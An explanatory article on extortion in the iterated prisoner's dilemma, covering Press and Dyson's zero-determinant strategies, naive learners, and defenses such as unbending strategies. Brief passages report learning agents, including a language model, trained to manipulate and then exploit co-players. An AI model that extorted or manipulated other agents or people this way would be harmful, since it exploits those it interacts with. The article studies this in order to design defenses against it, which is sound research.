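# Extortion learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning, and defenses against it

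## What are repeated games, naive learners and extortion?

In game theory, extortion is a way of playing a repeated game that makes cooperation the other player's best option but leaves most of the gain with the extortioner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, derived such strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers had studied for some sixty years without noticing them. Programs that learn by trial and error have since arrived at similar behavior, and researchers have trained a small language model to exploit another in much the same way. Anyone defending an agent against extortion also has to ask whether that agent will extort others.

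### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. With the payoffs that most of the literature uses, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
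|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better in both cases, and both players can work this out, so they both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. A player who always defects gets at least 1 in every round, so no player has to accept less than this mutual-defection payoff in the long run.

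In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet over many rounds and remember what happened, so defecting now can lower a player's payoff later. One strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments around 1980 and won both. Against tit-for-tat, a co-player who always cooperates earns 3 a round. One who always defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. One who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5. A purely selfish co-player should therefore cooperate if the game is likely to last long enough. With these payoffs, that means the chance of another round must be at least two in three after every round.

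If the players know which round is last, they will defect in it, because no later round remains in which to be punished. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn cooperation in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* gives the standard result that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known, and that cooperation becomes feasible when the players cannot anticipate the end.

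### Strategies as four numbers

A memory-one strategy bases each move only on the previous round. That round had one of four outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating describe the strategy: after both cooperated, after the player cooperated and the co-player defected, after the player defected and the co-player cooperated, and after both defected. Always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0), and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). The probabilities can also lie between 0 and 1. For example, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that overlooks one defection in three is (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3).

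A fifth number specifies the opening move, and Murase and Baek (2020) write it before the other four in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*. The opening move's effect on average payoffs often fades over a long game, but it persists when two tit-for-tat players meet. If both open with cooperation, each gets 3 every round. If only one does, they alternate between 5 and 0, and if neither does, each gets 1 every round.

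Four numbers may seem a thin description of a strategist. But Press and Dyson proved that a long memory is of no use against a player with a short one. For any strategy that draws on a long history, there is a memory-one strategy that produces the same scores against a memory-one opponent. (This concerns replies to a memory-one player. A longer memory can still help a player who wants to set the terms.)

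### Best replies and commitment

A best reply is the policy that earns a player the most against a given policy of the other player. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. The one-round game has a single Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, but the iterated game has infinitely many. In one, both players always defect and earn 1 each. In another, both play tit-for-tat and earn 3 each. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) stresses that agents have to reach a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium.

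Things change if one player can commit. A leader fixes a policy for good, and the follower, who knows or discovers it, plays the best reply. The leader is then choosing among the follower's answers:

| Leader's fixed policy | Follower's best reply | Leader's payoff per round | Follower's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0 | 5 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
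| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | Cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The last row is an example from Press and Dyson of a zero-determinant strategy, a memory-one strategy that forces a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Against a follower who always cooperates, this leader defects in four rounds out of eleven on average. The follower gets 3 in the other seven rounds and 0 in those four, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. This is less than the 3 per round from mutual cooperation, but the follower can't earn more against this leader by playing any other way.

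Unlike the tit-for-tat row, the bottom row depends on the leader's commitment to its strategy. If the follower cooperates in every round, the leader's best reply is to defect in every round and get 5, so the pair in the bottom row is not a Nash equilibrium. A follower who believes that the leader might relent also has a reason to hold out. Press and Dyson advise an extortioner facing an opponent who merely adapts to fix the strategy and leave it unchanged.

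### Naive learners

The follower in the table already knows the best reply, but a learning agent has to find it. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into action probabilities, depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In the simplest case these are the cooperation probabilities above; in larger systems they are the weights of a neural network.

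In policy-gradient methods, the agent plays a batch of games with its current policy and records the rewards that followed each action. It then adjusts its parameters slightly, so that actions followed by higher-than-usual rewards become more likely and the rest less likely, and repeats the process with a new batch.

A naive learner runs this loop as if the other players were scenery. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update as

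$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

Here $V^1$ is agent 1's expected total reward, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two agents' parameters, and $\delta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$ is the direction in which a small change to agent 1's parameters raises its reward fastest. The formula uses only the current value of $\theta^2$ and doesn't account for how it will change next, even though agent 2 may be learning by the same rule and reacting to what agent 1 does. Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" player is the same kind of learner, because he adjusts his play to raise his own score and has no theory about his opponent.

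Two naive learners usually learn to defect against each other. Suppose that both start out cooperating half the time, whatever happened in the round before. Defecting earns an extra 2 when the co-player cooperates and an extra 1 when it defects, so 1.5 on average. It does not lower later payoffs, because the co-player does not yet respond to earlier moves. Both agents therefore shift toward defection. Reciprocity would help, but most of its value comes only after the co-player has learned that cooperation now earns more and has changed its policy, and the naive update ignores this change. Once both agents always defect, they are in a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing its policy alone.

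Foerster and colleagues ran this experiment 50 times with payoffs of −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The naive learners ended with an average payoff of −1.98 a round, whether they estimated the gradient from sampled games or had the exact gradient, so noisy estimates do not explain the result. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) still describe cooperation among self-interested learners as a fundamental challenge in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Much of the work on this problem uses learning-aware agents, which account for how their own behavior changes what their co-players learn.

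### Extortion, exploited updates and fair punishment

An agent that can influence what another agent learns can use that influence for quite different purposes, and researchers often call more than one of these "extortion". Distinguishing them matters because a defense against one may do nothing about another.

Extortion in the strict sense works even on a co-player who makes no mistakes. The co-player's best reply to the extortioner in the table is to cooperate, which earns the co-player 0.91 more than the mutual-defection payoff, for a total of 1.91, and earns the extortioner 2.73 more. The ratio of the extortioner's gain to the co-player's, here 3, is called the extortion factor and written χ (the Greek letter chi). A factor of 1 is an equal split. The victim of extortion is better off than under mutual defection but gains less than the extortioner.

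A manipulator can instead exploit the update process, which means profiting from a co-player that learns slowly or draws the wrong lesson. Suppose the manipulator cooperates for 100 rounds while a learner gets into the habit of cooperating, then defects for 300 rounds before the learner's updates undo the habit. Over the 400 rounds the learner averages 0.75, less than the 1 it could have had by defecting from the start. A player who gave the best reply throughout would never average less than 1.

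Experiments can mix extortion with exploited updates. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against naive learners over a long series of games. Within a series, the trained agents first got the learners to defect rarely, then exploited them toward the end. Meulemans and colleagues call this extortion, and in a simpler setting with exact gradients they find policies that resemble Press and Dyson's. But the late exploitation looks more like exploited updates, since it yields the highest payoff against a learner with no time left to respond. To separate the two, one could hold the manipulator's treatment of the learner constant, let the learner finish learning, and see whether it still cooperates and where its payoff settles.

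Punishment can also enforce an equal split. A co-player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 in each round. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 and then 5, so each loses 1 point in total, and cooperation resumes. Murase and Baek call a strategy a "partner" if it reaches full cooperation with a copy of itself and if any co-player who pushes it below the mutual-cooperation payoff also ends up below that payoff.

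Partner strategies and extortion are easy to confuse because both punish defection. They are also mathematically related, since tit-for-tat is the χ = 1 case of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. The difference is that a co-player that always cooperates gets 3 points a round against tit-for-tat, but 1.91 against the extortioner in the table.

### What a defense has to achieve

A defense should keep the protected agent from losing much to a manipulator and from manipulating others. The agent may still punish, as long as the punishment enforces an equal split between the players.

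Either goal is easy to meet on its own. An agent that always defects never earns less than 1 a round, but it exploits anyone who cooperates with it, earning 5 a round. With a partner willing to cooperate in return, it earns 2 less a round than mutual cooperation would give it. An agent that always cooperates manipulates nobody but earns 0 a round against a defector.

A defense against extortion must also do more than ensure that an agent never scores less than its co-player. Murase and Baek call strategies with this guarantee "rivals", and their list includes always defect, tit-for-tat and the extortionate strategies themselves.

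Murase and Baek looked for a "friendly rival", a strategy that is both a partner and a rival. Tit-for-tat is one if players never make mistakes. If players sometimes defect by accident, the two roles are harder to combine, because a partner must forgive accidental defections, a rival must punish deliberate ones, and the two look identical. Murase and Baek searched the strategies that use no randomness. They found no friendly rivals among those that depend on only the last round, eight among the 65,536 that depend on the last two, and about seven trillion, or about one in 2.6 million, among those that depend on the last three.

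This is the closest published parallel to the two goals, but Murase and Baek also prefer strategies that outscore a player who always cooperates, because unconditional cooperators could otherwise spread through a population and make it vulnerable to defectors. Their favorite strategy, CAPRI, can therefore keep defecting against someone who never retaliates. That may be sound policy for a population, but for a single agent it fails the second goal, since the player who loses out has done nothing wrong.

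*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tests a language model for both self-protection and restraint. The model, which has seven billion parameters, learned to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma through Advantage Alignment, a learning-aware training method. It came close to the full cooperative payoff both with copies of itself and with an agent that always cooperates, and it defected against an agent that always defects. It did not exploit the unconditional cooperator, whereas CAPRI might. Neither fixed opponent was trying to extort anything, so the experiment is a weaker test of self-protection than of restraint.

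## How does a zero-determinant strategy force an unequal split?

Against a follower who always cooperates, an extortioner who plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) exceeds the mutual-defection payoff by three times as much as the follower does. Over a long game, this factor of 3 holds against any co-player, even one who keeps changing its policy. This is odd because each player's payoff depends on both players' moves, and the extortioner controls only its own.

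### Two players as a Markov chain

X is the extortioner and Y is the co-player. X's move is written first, so CD means X cooperated and Y defected. X cooperates with probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ after CC, CD, DC and DD. Y's probabilities $q_1, q_2, q_3, q_4$ follow the same order, but with Y's move first. After CD, for instance, Y has just defected against a cooperator, so Y cooperates with probability $q_3$. The standard payoff symbols are R for mutual cooperation (3), S for cooperating with a defector (0), T for defecting against a cooperator (5) and P for mutual defection (1).

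Suppose the last round was CD. X cooperates with probability $p_2$ and Y with probability $q_3$, so the next round is CC with probability $p_2q_3$, CD with probability $p_2(1-q_3)$, DC with probability $(1-p_2)q_3$ and DD with probability $(1-p_2)(1-q_3)$. These four probabilities form one row of a 4 × 4 matrix $M$, which has a row for each outcome of the last round. The other rows follow the same pattern, with $p_1$ and $q_1$ after CC, $p_3$ and $q_2$ after DC, and $p_4$ and $q_4$ after DD.

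The next state depends only on the present one, so the process is a Markov chain. Let $\mathbf v=(v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4)$ be the fractions of a long game that the players spend in CC, CD, DC and DD. These fractions stay the same from one round to the next, so $\mathbf v^{T}M=\mathbf v^{T}$. X's average payoff is then $s_X=\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf S_X$ with $\mathbf S_X=(R,S,T,P)$, and Y's is $s_Y=\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf S_Y$ with $\mathbf S_Y=(R,T,S,P)$.

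### A column that only one player controls

Press and Dyson rewrite the balance condition as $\mathbf v^{T}(M-I)=0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. By Cramer's rule, each entry of $\mathbf v$ is, up to sign and a common factor, a 3 × 3 determinant taken from the first three columns of $M-I$. It follows that for any four numbers $\mathbf f=(f_1,f_2,f_3,f_4)$, the sum $\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f$ is proportional to a 4 × 4 determinant with $\mathbf f$ as its last column. Adding the first column to the second and third leaves the determinant unchanged and produces

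$$D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf f)=\det\begin{pmatrix} -1+p_1q_1 & -1+p_1 & -1+q_1 & f_1\\ p_2q_3 & -1+p_2 & q_3 & f_2\\ p_3q_2 & p_3 & -1+q_2 & f_3\\ p_4q_4 & p_4 & q_4 & f_4\end{pmatrix}$$

The long-run payoffs are $s_X=D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf S_X)/D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf 1)$ and $s_Y=D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf S_Y)/D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf 1)$, where $\mathbf 1=(1,1,1,1)$. Dividing by $D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf 1)$ makes the fractions of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes add up to 1.

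The second column, $\tilde{\mathbf p}=(-1+p_1,\,-1+p_2,\,p_3,\,p_4)$, contains none of Y's probabilities, so X sets it alone. A determinant is also linear in its last column, which means that any weighted sum of the two payoffs is again a ratio of determinants:

$$\alpha s_X+\beta s_Y+\gamma=\frac{D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\alpha\mathbf S_X+\beta\mathbf S_Y+\gamma\mathbf 1)}{D(\mathbf p,\mathbf q,\mathbf 1)}$$

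Suppose X chooses its four probabilities so that $\tilde{\mathbf p}=\alpha\mathbf S_X+\beta\mathbf S_Y+\gamma\mathbf 1$. The second and fourth columns of the numerator are then identical, which makes the determinant zero and gives the "zero-determinant" strategy its name. So $\alpha s_X+\beta s_Y+\gamma=0$ whatever $\mathbf q$ is, and the two payoffs must lie on a line that X has chosen.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a shorter and more illuminating proof that needs no determinants. The entries of $\tilde{\mathbf p}$ are changes in X's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. After CC, X has just cooperated and will do so again with probability $p_1$, a change of $p_1-1$. After DC, X has just defected and will cooperate with probability $p_3$, a change of $p_3$. These changes add up to the difference between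 X's chance of cooperating at the end and at the start, which is never more than 1, so the average change per round shrinks to zero over many rounds. If X chooses its probabilities so that each change equals a weighted sum of that round's payoffs, the same weighted sum of the average payoffs must also shrink to zero.

The linear relation between the two payoffs holds however Y chooses its moves, even if Y has a long memory or a learning rule that revises its policy after every round. Press and Dyson prove separately that Y cannot escape it by switching strategy faster than the Markov chain reaches its stationary distribution.

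### The extortion formula

To extort, X wants its own gain over P to be χ times Y's gain, or $s_X-P=\chi(s_Y-P)$ with χ greater than 1. It gets this by setting

$$\tilde{\mathbf p}=\phi\left[(\mathbf S_X-P\mathbf 1)-\chi(\mathbf S_Y-P\mathbf 1)\right]$$

where φ (the Greek letter phi) is a positive number that X can choose within limits. Solving for the four probabilities gives

$$\begin{aligned}p_1&=1-\phi(\chi-1)(R-P)\\ p_2&=1-\phi\left[(P-S)+\chi(T-P)\right]\\ p_3&=\phi\left[(T-P)+\chi(P-S)\right]\\ p_4&=0\end{aligned}$$

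With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these become $1-2\phi(\chi-1)$, $1-\phi(4\chi+1)$, $\phi(\chi+4)$ and 0. Probabilities can't be negative, so φ can be at most $1/(4\chi+1)$. For χ = 3 the limit is 1/13, and the example uses half of that, φ = 1/26:

| Last round (X, Y) | X's gain over 1 | Y's gain over 1 | X's gain minus 3 × Y's | Change in X's chance of cooperating | X cooperates next with probability |
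|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows how far each round departs from the three-to-one split. Mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 2, which is too generous to Y by this standard, so X defects in the next round with probability 2/13. X becomes more cooperative only after a round in which it exploits Y. After mutual defection neither player has gained anything, so X has nothing to correct and keeps defecting, and Y has to cooperate first.

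φ controls how sharply X reacts to each departure, which affects how long the split takes to establish but not the split itself. By the counting argument, after $N$ rounds the expected gap per round between X's gain and three times Y's gain is at most $1/(\phi N)$ points. Here that is $26/N$, or 0.26 after 100 rounds and 0.026 after 1,000. If φ were 0, X would repeat its previous move forever and enforce nothing.

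### What the victim earns

If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. X switches from CC to DC with probability 2/13, or 4/26, and back with probability 7/26. In the long run, the switches in each direction balance, so the players spend 7/11 of their rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. This gives the average payoffs of 21/11 (1.91) for Y and 41/11 (3.73) for X.

The same calculation for any χ gives X $(2+13\chi)/(2+3\chi)$ and Y $(12+3\chi)/(2+3\chi)$:

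| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner | Co-player who always cooperates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| Limit as χ grows | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

Raising χ brings the extortioner diminishing returns. Going from χ = 3 to an enormous χ would give X only another 0.6 a round, and it would take away nearly all of the 0.91 that Y gains by cooperating. In the limit, Y gets 1 whether or not it cooperates, so it has no reason to cooperate. Extortion also lowers the players' combined payoff, because X has to defect in some rounds to get its larger share.

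### Why a payoff-maximizing learner gives in

Because the payoffs lie on a rising line, Y cannot improve its own payoff without improving X's three times as much. That alone doesn't show that full cooperation is Y's best choice, since Y might do better by cooperating for a while and then defecting to get 5. The second-to-last column of the table above rules this out. X's increases and decreases in cooperation must balance, so every round of CD requires 13/7 rounds of DC, and every round of CC requires 4/7 of a round of DC.

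Y gains 4 in a CD round and loses 1 in each DC round that accompanies it, for a net gain of 15/7 over 20/7 rounds, or 0.75 a round. In a CC round Y gains 2, and after subtracting its losses in the accompanying DC rounds, it nets 10/7 over 11/7 rounds, or about 0.91 a round. Y gains nothing in DD rounds. It therefore does best by never defecting, which leaves only CC rounds and the DC rounds that accompany them.

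A learner does not need to work any of this out to start cooperating. Suppose it always defects at first, then tries cooperating once after a round of mutual defection. It gets 1 less in that round than it would from mutual defection. X cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26 and, after each round in which it does, cooperates again with probability 1/2, for an average of 7/13 rounds. The learner, now defecting again, gains 4 in each of those rounds. Its expected gain is therefore 28/13, or about 1.15 after subtracting the initial loss of 1, so it will learn to cooperate more often after mutual defection. For general χ the net gain is $15/(4\chi+1)$, so an extortioner that demands a larger share also gives a weaker first signal.

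Press and Dyson had only numerical evidence that such small improvements lead all the way to full cooperation. They set χ to 5 and let Y start from full defection and climb toward higher payoffs under ten different assumptions about which of its probabilities it could change most easily. X ended with its maximum of 3.94 every time. Chen and Zinger later proved the result for games in which S + T lies between 2P and 2R, which the usual payoffs satisfy because 5 lies between 2 and 6. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) explains that outside that range a learner may stop at a local optimum short of full cooperation. In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2022), Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose extended the proof to players who discount future payoffs.

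These proofs assume a learner that compares exact long-run payoffs and accepts only improvements. A reinforcement learner instead estimates its payoffs from a limited number of games, and a bad estimate can temporarily move it toward a strategy with a lower payoff.

### When the other player also holds a line

Extortion stops paying if both players try it. Let Y enforce a factor of χ′, so that $s_X-1=\chi(s_Y-1)$ and $s_Y-1=\chi'(s_X-1)$. Substituting one into the other gives

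$$s_X-1=\chi\chi'(s_X-1)$$

If χχ′ is anything other than 1, the only solution is $s_X=s_Y=1$. Two extortioners thus hold each other to the mutual-defection payoff.

Tit-for-tat does the same to an extortioner. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formula gives (1, 0, 1, 0), so tit-for-tat enforces equal gains. The extortioner's gain can be both equal to tit-for-tat's and three times as large only if both gains are zero. When the extortioner occasionally defects, tit-for-tat defects in reply, and once both defect in the same round, neither ever cooperates again. If both open with cooperation, they reach mutual defection in about nine rounds on average. Tit-for-tat denies the extortioner its gain, but also gives up the 0.91 a round it could have had by submitting.

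When two tit-for-tat players meet, χχ′ equals 1 and the two lines coincide. The equations then require only that both players get the same payoff, so how much they get depends heavily on their opening moves.

### Equalizers and generous strategies

Extortion fixes a line through the point where both players get P, but X can choose other points. A more general form is

$$s_X-\kappa=\chi(s_Y-\kappa)$$

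where the baseline κ (kappa) can lie anywhere from P to R. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study the strategies with κ = R and χ greater than 1, which they call generous. (They define χ the other way up, so their values are below 1.) An extortioner takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. A generous player instead takes the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation. If the players don't both get 3, the generous one gets less.

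Equalizers force a flat line. X sets α to 0 and so fixes Y's payoff at a chosen value between P and R, whatever Y does. The table gives one example of each kind, with average payoffs per round for X and then Y:

| X's strategy | What X enforces | Y always cooperates | Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | X's gain over 1 is three times Y's | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
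| Tit-for-tat (1, 0, 1, 0) | Equal payoffs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Generous (1, 13/22, 1/2, 2/11) | X's shortfall from 3 is three times Y's | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Equalizer (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | Y gets exactly 2 | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |

The generous strategy never extorts, and Y does best against it by cooperating, which earns Y 3. It protects its user poorly, because an opponent who keeps defecting pushes the user's score below the 1 it could have secured by defecting. Tit-for-tat, which keeps both players' scores equal, doesn't have this weakness.

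An equalizer gives Y no reason to cooperate or to defect, so X's own payoff depends on what Y happens to do. Press and Dyson show that X cannot fix its own payoff in the same way, because the equations would require impossible probabilities, except in the degenerate case (1, 1, 0, 0), where X never changes its move. They also warn that X could raise or lower Y's payoff according to some feature of Y's last thousand moves, and so train Y to show that feature. Two players who both know about equalizers could also use them in a friendlier way, with each setting the other's payoff to 3.

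*Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) proves that, besides zero-determinant strategies, the only memory-one strategies that force a linear relation between the players' payoffs are those that ignore the past and cooperate with the same probability in every round. Always defecting is one of them. Its line slopes downward because each time Y cooperates, Y loses 1 and X gains 4. A selfish learner facing this strategy therefore moves toward defection, whereas an extortioner's upward-sloping line leads it to cooperate.

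### A fixed strategy, long play and little noise

The theorem assumes that X keeps its strategy fixed while the average payoffs settle, although Y can change strategy without affecting the result. If X adjusts its strategy in response to Y, it must first observe Y long enough to learn Y's strategy, which may have changed again by then. Press and Dyson conclude that X should vary its strategy only slowly. The derivation also assumes that the same game is repeated, so it must be extended to cover games whose state changes with the players' actions.

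The game must also last long enough. In Ichinose and Masuda's model, another round follows each one with probability $w$, which has the same effect as discounting future payoffs. With the usual payoffs, extortion is possible only if $w$ is above 1/2, which makes the expected length more than two rounds. The smallest extortion factor X can enforce is 1.31 at $w=0.9$, 3 at $w=9/13$ (about 0.69), and 6 at $w=0.6$, so shortening the game rules out mild extortion before severe extortion.

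Within these limits, the split that X enforces barely changes. X has to open with defection and divide each of its four probabilities by $w$. At $w=0.9$, the running example becomes roughly (0.94, 0.56, 0.30, 0), and a co-player who always cooperates still averages 1.91 a round. A generous player has to open with cooperation. No player can enforce exactly equal payoffs when $w$ is below 1, because the first move always has some effect on the average. For example, if Y opens with defection against a tit-for-tat player who opens with cooperation, Y keeps a small advantage.

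Errors do more damage to extortion. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) considers players who sometimes misread each other's moves. X can still force a linear relation between the payoffs, but with even slight noise it is no longer guaranteed to earn at least as much as Y. After both players defect, X sometimes believes that Y cooperated and may cooperate in response. If Y defects again, this raises Y's payoff and lowers X's. The paper calls the form of extortion that remains possible "weak extortion". When Y's payoff rises, X's still rises by a fixed multiple of Y's gain, greater than one, but the baseline from which these gains are measured is now higher than the mutual-defection payoff.

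Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, derive how high that baseline has to be. With χ = 3, no discounting, and expected payoffs that stay at 5, 3, 1 and 0 despite the errors, the lowest possible baseline is 1.04 if each player misreads one move in a hundred, so X loses little. The minimum rises to 1.44 at one misreading in ten and 1.875 at one in six. Beyond that rate, X can no longer enforce a factor of 3. With one misreading in ten, any extortion also requires the chance of another round to exceed 0.61, compared with 0.5 without errors.

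## When does refusing an extortioner pay?

An extortioner with a factor of 3 depends on its co-player's cooperation. If the co-player always defects, both get 1 a round, which is 0.91 less for the co-player and 2.73 less for the extortioner than if the co-player always cooperated. Refusing only some of the time also lowers the extortioner's payoff by three times as much as the co-player's. But if the extortioner never changes its strategy, the co-player loses payoff by refusing and gets nothing in return.

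Refusing can benefit the co-player if the extortioner might settle for an equal split. The co-player would then get 3 a round instead of the 1.91 it gets by submitting. It recovers what it lost by refusing once it has played five-sixths as many fair rounds as it spent refusing. For a general factor χ, it needs $5/(3(\chi-1))$ fair rounds for each round of refusal, which is 1.67 at χ = 2 and 0.19 at χ = 10. Severe extortion can therefore be worth resisting even when few rounds are left.

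Suppose that 100 rounds remain, and the co-player plans to refuse for 20 of them and then submit if nothing has changed. It would lose about 18 points by refusing and gain 87 over the other 80 rounds if the plan worked, so the plan is worthwhile if it has at least a 21% chance of working. The extortioner loses 2 points in each round of the standoff compared with an equal split, and gains only 0.73 a round over an equal split if the co-player then submits. It therefore needs 2.75 rounds of submission to make up for each round of standoff.

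Always defecting is a poor way to refuse, though, because a refusal meant to change the extortioner's behavior has to reward fairness as well as punish extortion. An extortioner that turns fair still can't get more than 1 a round from a co-player who always defects, so it has no reason to change. Tit-for-tat also holds the extortioner to 1, but a fair player gets 3 against it.

### Learners that only move uphill

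A naive learner can't make this kind of investment, because it would have to accept a lower payoff now to change the other player. Miyagawa and colleagues prove that such a learner gives in to a fixed extortioner. They describe its progress as an "adapting path", a series of strategies that each earn more than the last, ending only when no further improvement is possible.

The proof shows that a learner never lowers its payoff by raising any of the four cooperation probabilities that depend on the previous round, whatever the other three are. Cooperating in the first round can lower the payoff of a learner that mostly defects afterward, but it raises the payoff once the other probabilities are high enough. The learner ends up cooperating in the first round, after mutual cooperation, and after it cooperated and the extortioner defected. Its other two probabilities no longer matter, because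 they apply only after it has defected.

So a learner of this kind never settles into refusing, however unequal the split. An agent that refuses must either follow a fixed rule or consider that the extortioner may change.

### Unbending strategies

In *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, Chen and Fu (2022) reverse the usual roles by fixing the target's strategy and letting the extortioner adapt. They call a memory-one strategy "unbending" if, against every extortioner with χ above 1, the extortioner's payoff falls as χ rises and does not depend on φ, the number that controls how sharply the extortioner reacts. Without the second condition, the extortioner might be able to recover some of its losses by adjusting φ.

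The generous strategy (1, 13/22, 1/2, 2/11) is an example. Let X be the extortioner and Y the generous player. Each enforces a line:

$$s_X-1=\chi(s_Y-1),\qquad s_Y-3=3(s_X-3)$$

Both equations must hold, so the payoffs lie where the two lines cross. Solving for X's payoff gives

$$s_X=\frac{7\chi-1}{3\chi-1}$$

At χ = 3, X gets 2.5 and Y gets 1.5. If X lowers χ to 2, X gets 2.6 and Y gets 1.8, and as χ approaches 1, both payoffs approach 3. The derivative of X's payoff with respect to χ is $-4/(3\chi-1)^2$, which is negative for every χ above 1. An extortioner that keeps adjusting χ to raise its payoff will therefore keep lowering χ until it plays like tit-for-tat and splits the gains equally.

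Demanding a larger share lowers X's own payoff here because Y's line slopes upward, so the two payoffs rise or fall together along it. The larger demand moves the crossing point down Y's line, and X gets a larger share of a much smaller gain.

To find all such strategies, Chen and Fu first look for those against which halving φ doesn't change X's payoff. This leaves six families. In one, which includes always cooperating, X's payoff rises with χ. In another, Y never cooperates after mutual defection, and X gets 1 at every χ above 1. For the other four, X's payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in χ, and Chen and Fu use its derivative to find which cooperation probabilities make the payoff fall as χ rises.

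One resulting group consists of every zero-determinant strategy that enforces a rising line with χ above 1 and a baseline above the mutual-defection payoff. Another consists of strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation and never cooperate after exploiting a cooperator, so $q_1=1$ and $q_3=0$. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other two probabilities must satisfy

$$\frac{3}{19}<q_2<1,\qquad 0<q_4\le\frac{2(1-q_2)(19q_2-3)}{3q_2^2-q_2+30}$$

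Here $q_2$ is Y's chance of cooperating after being exploited, and $q_4$ is its chance of cooperating after mutual defection. Y has to cooperate fairly often after being exploited, but only occasionally after mutual defection. If it cooperates too often after mutual defection, a harsh extortioner can profit by continuing to defect.

The PSO Gambler, (1, 0.522, 0, 0.121), meets these conditions. Researchers found it with particle swarm optimization, a search method in which many candidate solutions move around and share information about the best ones so far. With $q_2=0.522$, the upper limit on $q_4$ is 0.218, so the Gambler is well inside it. The table compares it with other fixed strategies, giving the extortioner's average payoff first and the co-player's second:

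| Co-player's fixed strategy | χ just above 1 | χ = 2 | χ = 3 | χ = 10 | Unbending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.50, 2.25 | 3.73, 1.91 | 4.13, 1.31 | No |
| Generous (1, 13/22, 1/2, 2/11) | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.60, 1.80 | 2.50, 1.50 | 2.38, 1.14 | Yes |
| PSO Gambler | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.99, 1.50 | 1.91, 1.30 | 1.84, 1.08 | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.25, 1.63 | 2.36, 1.45 | 2.56, 1.16 | No |
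| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Borderline |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No |

Tit-for-tat is a borderline case because it punishes all extortion equally. An extortioner that lowers χ from 3 to 2 earns no more than before, and it earns a payoff of 3 only if it becomes exactly fair and both players are cooperating. An extortioner that understands the game therefore has a strong incentive to become fair, but one that learns by small adjustments gets no signal to move in that direction.

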